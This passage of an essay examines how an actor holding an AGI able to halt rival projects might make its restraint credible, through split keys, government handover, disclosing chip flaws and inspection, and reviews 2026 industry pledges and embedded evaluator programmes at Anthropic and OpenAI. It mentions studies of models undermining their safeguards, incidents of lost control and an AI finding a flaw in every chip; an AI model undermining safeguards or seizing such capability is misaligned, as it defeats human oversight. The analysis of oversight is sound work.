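|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67% | nearly 100% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 99% |
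| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 59% |

Requiring three of the five seems a good compromise only if the keyholders are independent, which five executives of one company aren't. Rivals are much more independent of each other, so the split would be most effective if, say, the United States and China each held one of two necessary keys. Neither could then use the system against the other, but they could still use it together against everyone else, as the leaders of Pimpale's treaty project could. Whoever runs the computer on which the parties combine their keys might also copy the unlocked model, and the others would have to guard against that for as long as the system existed.

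A laboratory could hand the capability to a government. In July 2017 Brockman outlined three stages for OpenAI, from a nonprofit to a company to a "Government project", and wrote "when: ??" beside the last. Everybody would notice such a handover, and the laboratory couldn't easily take its system back from a state.

The citizens of a country with working courts and elections might well prefer their government to hold the capability, since they have some means of checking it. Foreigners have none, and a handover from a lab would give the capability to an actor that also has an army and perhaps nuclear weapons. China's government, for example, would hardly be reassured by a handover to the US government. One reader of Pimpale's essay wonders whether people at Anthropic or OpenAI who believed they had a decisive advantage would use it, give it to the government or do something else, and admits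 to not knowing what to do in their place.

**Giving rivals the means to resist.** Suppose the capability rests on a flaw common to every AI chip. The holder can tell its rivals about the flaw, and they can fix it and test the repair without trusting anyone. Nobody can take the information back. Of the five options, this one comes closest to both removing the capability and letting rivals confirm for themselves that it is gone.

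Revealing a flaw gives up only one method of attack. A holder with ten flaws could reveal nine and look generous while keeping the tenth. Its AGI could also look for more, so the holder would have to keep reporting what the AGI found for as long as it was running.

Sharing the AGI itself would go much further. When Altman first proposed the project to Musk in 2015, he described using the first general AI for individual empowerment, a distributed future that he thought was the safest. For a team that fears a lethal AGI, this is the least attractive option, because it increases the number of projects that might build one. Even helping rivals defend their data centres has a drawback, because a reckless project with excellent defences is harder for anyone to stop, including its own government and the states that Hendrycks and colleagues count on to sabotage it.

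Admitting inspectors doesn't reduce the holder's capability. It only lets others learn about that capability in time to react. How much a clean inspection reassures them depends on how likely the inspectors were to find anything hidden. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the holder has kept a secret copy of a model it claimed to have deleted. Inspectors then search and find nothing, though they would find such a copy only 60% of the time. The rival should lower its estimate to 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5), or 29%. To bring it below 10%, the inspectors would need to be able to find a hidden copy about 89% of the time.

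Inspectors can report only what the holder is able to do and has done so far. They may read its plans and interview its staff, but they can't observe a decision it hasn't made yet. So inspection is most useful for checking the other measures, for instance by confirming that a model now needs three keys.

### Promises that companies made in 2026

No company can halt every rival AGI project, so nobody has yet been in a position to promise not to. But AI companies have made other promises about how they'll develop AI, and these give some idea of how long voluntary limits last and how well outsiders can check them.

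Anthropic used to pledge that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge, and under its new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company had written the rule itself and could change it, and nobody outside had the power to enforce the original. But it made the change publicly, and it had a respectable argument that one company pausing while others continue may not make anyone safer.

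A holder able to halt its rivals would have a very large lead, so that argument wouldn't excuse it. The episode is therefore weaker evidence about such a holder than it first looks. But it does show that a pledge written without competition in mind can become inconvenient within a few years, and that whoever made the pledge is free to decide when that has happened.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and proposed placing independent evaluators inside the leading laboratories. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". At the end of the month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to use independent outside auditors or evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Trump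 praising the executives' "tremendous self-policing" and describes him as unwilling to impede the industry's growth.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun receiving employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, and that Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing what they cover.

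Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels carry out only narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also pays one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing against that kind of commercial tie.

Under an earlier arrangement, METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. In results released on 5 November, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. It thought much of the speedup came from AI helping to build AI. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* also quotes METR's judgment that Anthropic's public risk report from August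 "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Most of that acceleration came before Amodei's call to slow down, so the finding isn't evidence that the company ignored its own advice afterwards.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the company's policy and concluded that its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed too. A self-imposed threshold for using a rival-halting capability could be just as open to interpretation, and the holder would be the first to interpret it.

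Outsiders couldn't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the details would risk giving others a roadmap.

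He may well be right, and his reason would be even stronger for a capability to halt rivals. The evidence that would best convince a rival of what the holder can and can't do would also help the rival copy the capability. Japan had the same problem before its war with Russia in 1904.

OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the safeguards around them. Apollo may publicly explain the limits it worked under.

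These terms give assessors less access than employees have. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't approved in advance, and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord, but not the more precise promise Altman made in September.

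In October OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for breaking its rules on handling sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But if other employees believe the two men, they'll be more careful about what they tell evaluators, and Boise State Public Radio quotes one researcher on how much evaluators depend on employees to point out what they've missed.

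Three months is too short to judge either programme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also notes that OpenAI is acting under pressure, with California suing it over what the state's attorney general calls 80 incidents of lost control. Companies under that much scrutiny have stronger reasons to keep their promises than a holder whose rivals and government could no longer threaten it.

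Suppose, though, that embedded evaluators discovered that a model had found a flaw in every AI chip. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes Anthropic's terms as allowing redactions only in narrow categories such as customer data and model architecture, so METR could probably announce that the flaw existed. Chip makers would start looking for it, and the capability might not last long. OpenAI's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, let the company ask Apollo to leave out confidential evidence behind its conclusions. They also bar Apollo from publishing something it learned only from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Under these terms, rivals might learn that a dangerous capability existed without learning enough to defend themselves against it, which would give them a reason to attack.
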